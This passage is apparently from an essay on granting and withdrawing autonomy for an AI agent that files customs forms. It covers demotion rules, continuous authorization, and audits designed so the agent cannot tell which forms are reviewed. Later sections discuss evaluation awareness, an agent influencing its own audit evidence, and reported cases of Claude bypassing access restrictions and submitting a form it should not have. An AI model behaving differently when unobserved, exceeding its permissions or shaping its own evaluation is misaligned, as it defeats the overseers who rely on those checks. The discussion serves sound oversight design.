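Averaging over the whole record has the opposite fault, because the clean forms that led to the promotion delay the demotion. If the failure rate jumped to 20%, it would take about 24 audited forms, or 240 filings, to push the overall average above 8%.

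A rule based on recent forms avoids this. Suppose the company demotes the agent when three of the last 20 audited forms are wrong. For an agent that fails 3.5% of the time, any one check has about a 3% chance of a false alarm. But if a clerk applies the rule after every audited form, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year's 100 audited forms is about 26%. Checking once per batch of 20 reduces it to 15%. Requiring four failures reduces it to 6% even with a check after every form, but a real rise in the failure rate to 20% would then continue for about 200 filings on average before the agent was demoted. The company should simulate a whole year of checks for any rule it considers, because the error rate of a single check is a poor guide to the error rate over the year.

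Under a better rule, the company responds to the first audited failure by reviewing the next 20 forms in full. It demotes the agent if two or more are wrong and otherwise returns to the normal audit.

| Rule (10% audit) | Forms until demotion if 20% fail | Wrong forms that get out | Forms between needless demotions if 3.5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three failures in the last 20 audited | about 155 | 28 | about 3,000 |
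| One audited failure, then two in the next 20 | about 64 | 10 | about 2,000 |

The second rule reacts much faster and is only slightly more prone to false alarms. The extra reviews cost about $260 a year. A needless demotion, in which 42 forms from a good agent are reviewed, costs about $95 after subtracting the mistakes the review prevents. Leaving an agent with a 20% failure rate alone for 100 forms costs $600. It therefore makes sense to demote on weaker evidence than promotion requires. A seized shipment should suspend the agent at once, whatever the count.

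Weber and Taneja build a similar asymmetry into their scheme. The system withdraws autonomy automatically when the correction rate in a batch passes a limit or the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar. They use a rate so that ordinary noise doesn't make the level swing back and forth. To regain the level, the agent has to meet every promotion condition again and receive a new human authorisation.

Measured quality may fall because the agent has got worse, because the expert whose work it imitates has changed methods, or because the grading standard has changed. If the company's clerks start failing forms for a missing postcode that they used to ignore, rolling back the model won't help. The company should regrade the old forms by the new standard before comparing the two periods.

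### Who controls the evidence

In Weber and Taneja's scheme the agent cannot promote itself, but that rule is easy to break indirectly. An agent that can edit the log, choose which of its forms are audited or grade its own work has some control over its autonomy level, even if a manager signs the promotion. A department that saves review time by promoting the agent shouldn't grade the forms either, and whoever approves the promotion should be accountable for any resulting losses.

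A promotion must also end when the evidence behind it no longer applies. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that keeps recalculating what an agent may do. A person or organisation sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and within that ceiling its current authority depends on evidence that is valid and applies to the agent and its surroundings as they are now. After a model update, the 42 clean forms would still be valid evidence, because nobody disputes the grades, but they might no longer apply to the updated agent.

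Developers update agents, but some agents also rewrite their own prompts, memory and skills as they work. In Shajari's system, an agent doesn't automatically keep its authority after such a change. The system can also reduce an agent's authority when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. During a severe disruption, the system can cut the agent's limits or require approval for each trade, then restore its authority once new evidence supports doing so.

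An agent may lose permission for an order after queuing it but before the order goes out. To catch this, Shajari gives each state of authority a number. If the order was permitted under number 41 and the current number is 42, the last checkpoint rejects the order before it reaches the broker. The trading company needs the same safeguard. If it demotes the agent on Monday morning, the customs forms that the agent queued over the weekend should wait for a clerk.

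Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker, which shows that the mechanism can work in one setting. The tests don't show how much evidence an agent should need for a given level of authority, so the company would still have to set its own thresholds. The system also counts evidence either fully or not at all, whereas a power prior can give it partial weight. The all-or-nothing rule is simpler to enforce, but it wastes useful evidence after a minor change to a prompt.

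### A record earned under review

Everything above assumes that the agent fails as often without review as with it. This may be false even if the log keeps assisted runs separate, because clerks who know they will have to approve a form may attach cleaner documents.

Language models may also respond to signs that someone is testing or watching them. OpenAI calls one form of this "metagaming", or reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the task. This reasoning is harmless in itself, but a model could act on its conclusions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

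Models seem to be showing more signs of knowing when they are being evaluated. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI's November safety overview, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already cautioned that finding no failures in tests doesn't prove a model is reliable in other settings.

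This problem is separate from having a short record. With a thousand approved forms, we could estimate the failure rate under approval to within about a percentage point, but the sample would include no forms that the agent filed believing nobody would look. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval around what may be the wrong number, and no choice of prior or K corrects for that.

It is unclear how much this matters for customs forms. The evidence about awareness comes from tests of whether models follow rules, and it gives no particular reason to expect an unwatched agent to misread more tariff codes. The greater worry is that an agent will go beyond its instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around access restrictions on real websites or submitted a sensitive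 form that it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. These cases show that an agent can take steps that a grade on the finished task would miss, although they don't show that Claude behaved differently because it thought nobody was watching. The company should therefore audit what the agent did along the way as well as the form it produced.

The company can collect better evidence by making reviewed and unreviewed work look the same to the agent. During the trial, the agent could submit every form to a holding queue, using the same prompt and tools whether or not a clerk checks the queue before release. After promotion, the company should draw the audit sample only after the agent has finished the forms, so that the agent can't tell from the task which ones a clerk will see.

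It can then compare the audited forms with the others on an outcome it observes for both, such as how often the customs office returns them. This requires clerks to audit copies and leave the filed forms unchanged, which is acceptable only for low-stakes forms. Even then the test is weak. With 100 audited forms and 900 others in a year, and a return rate of about 3.5%, the two groups' rates would have to differ by nearly four percentage points to stand out from chance.
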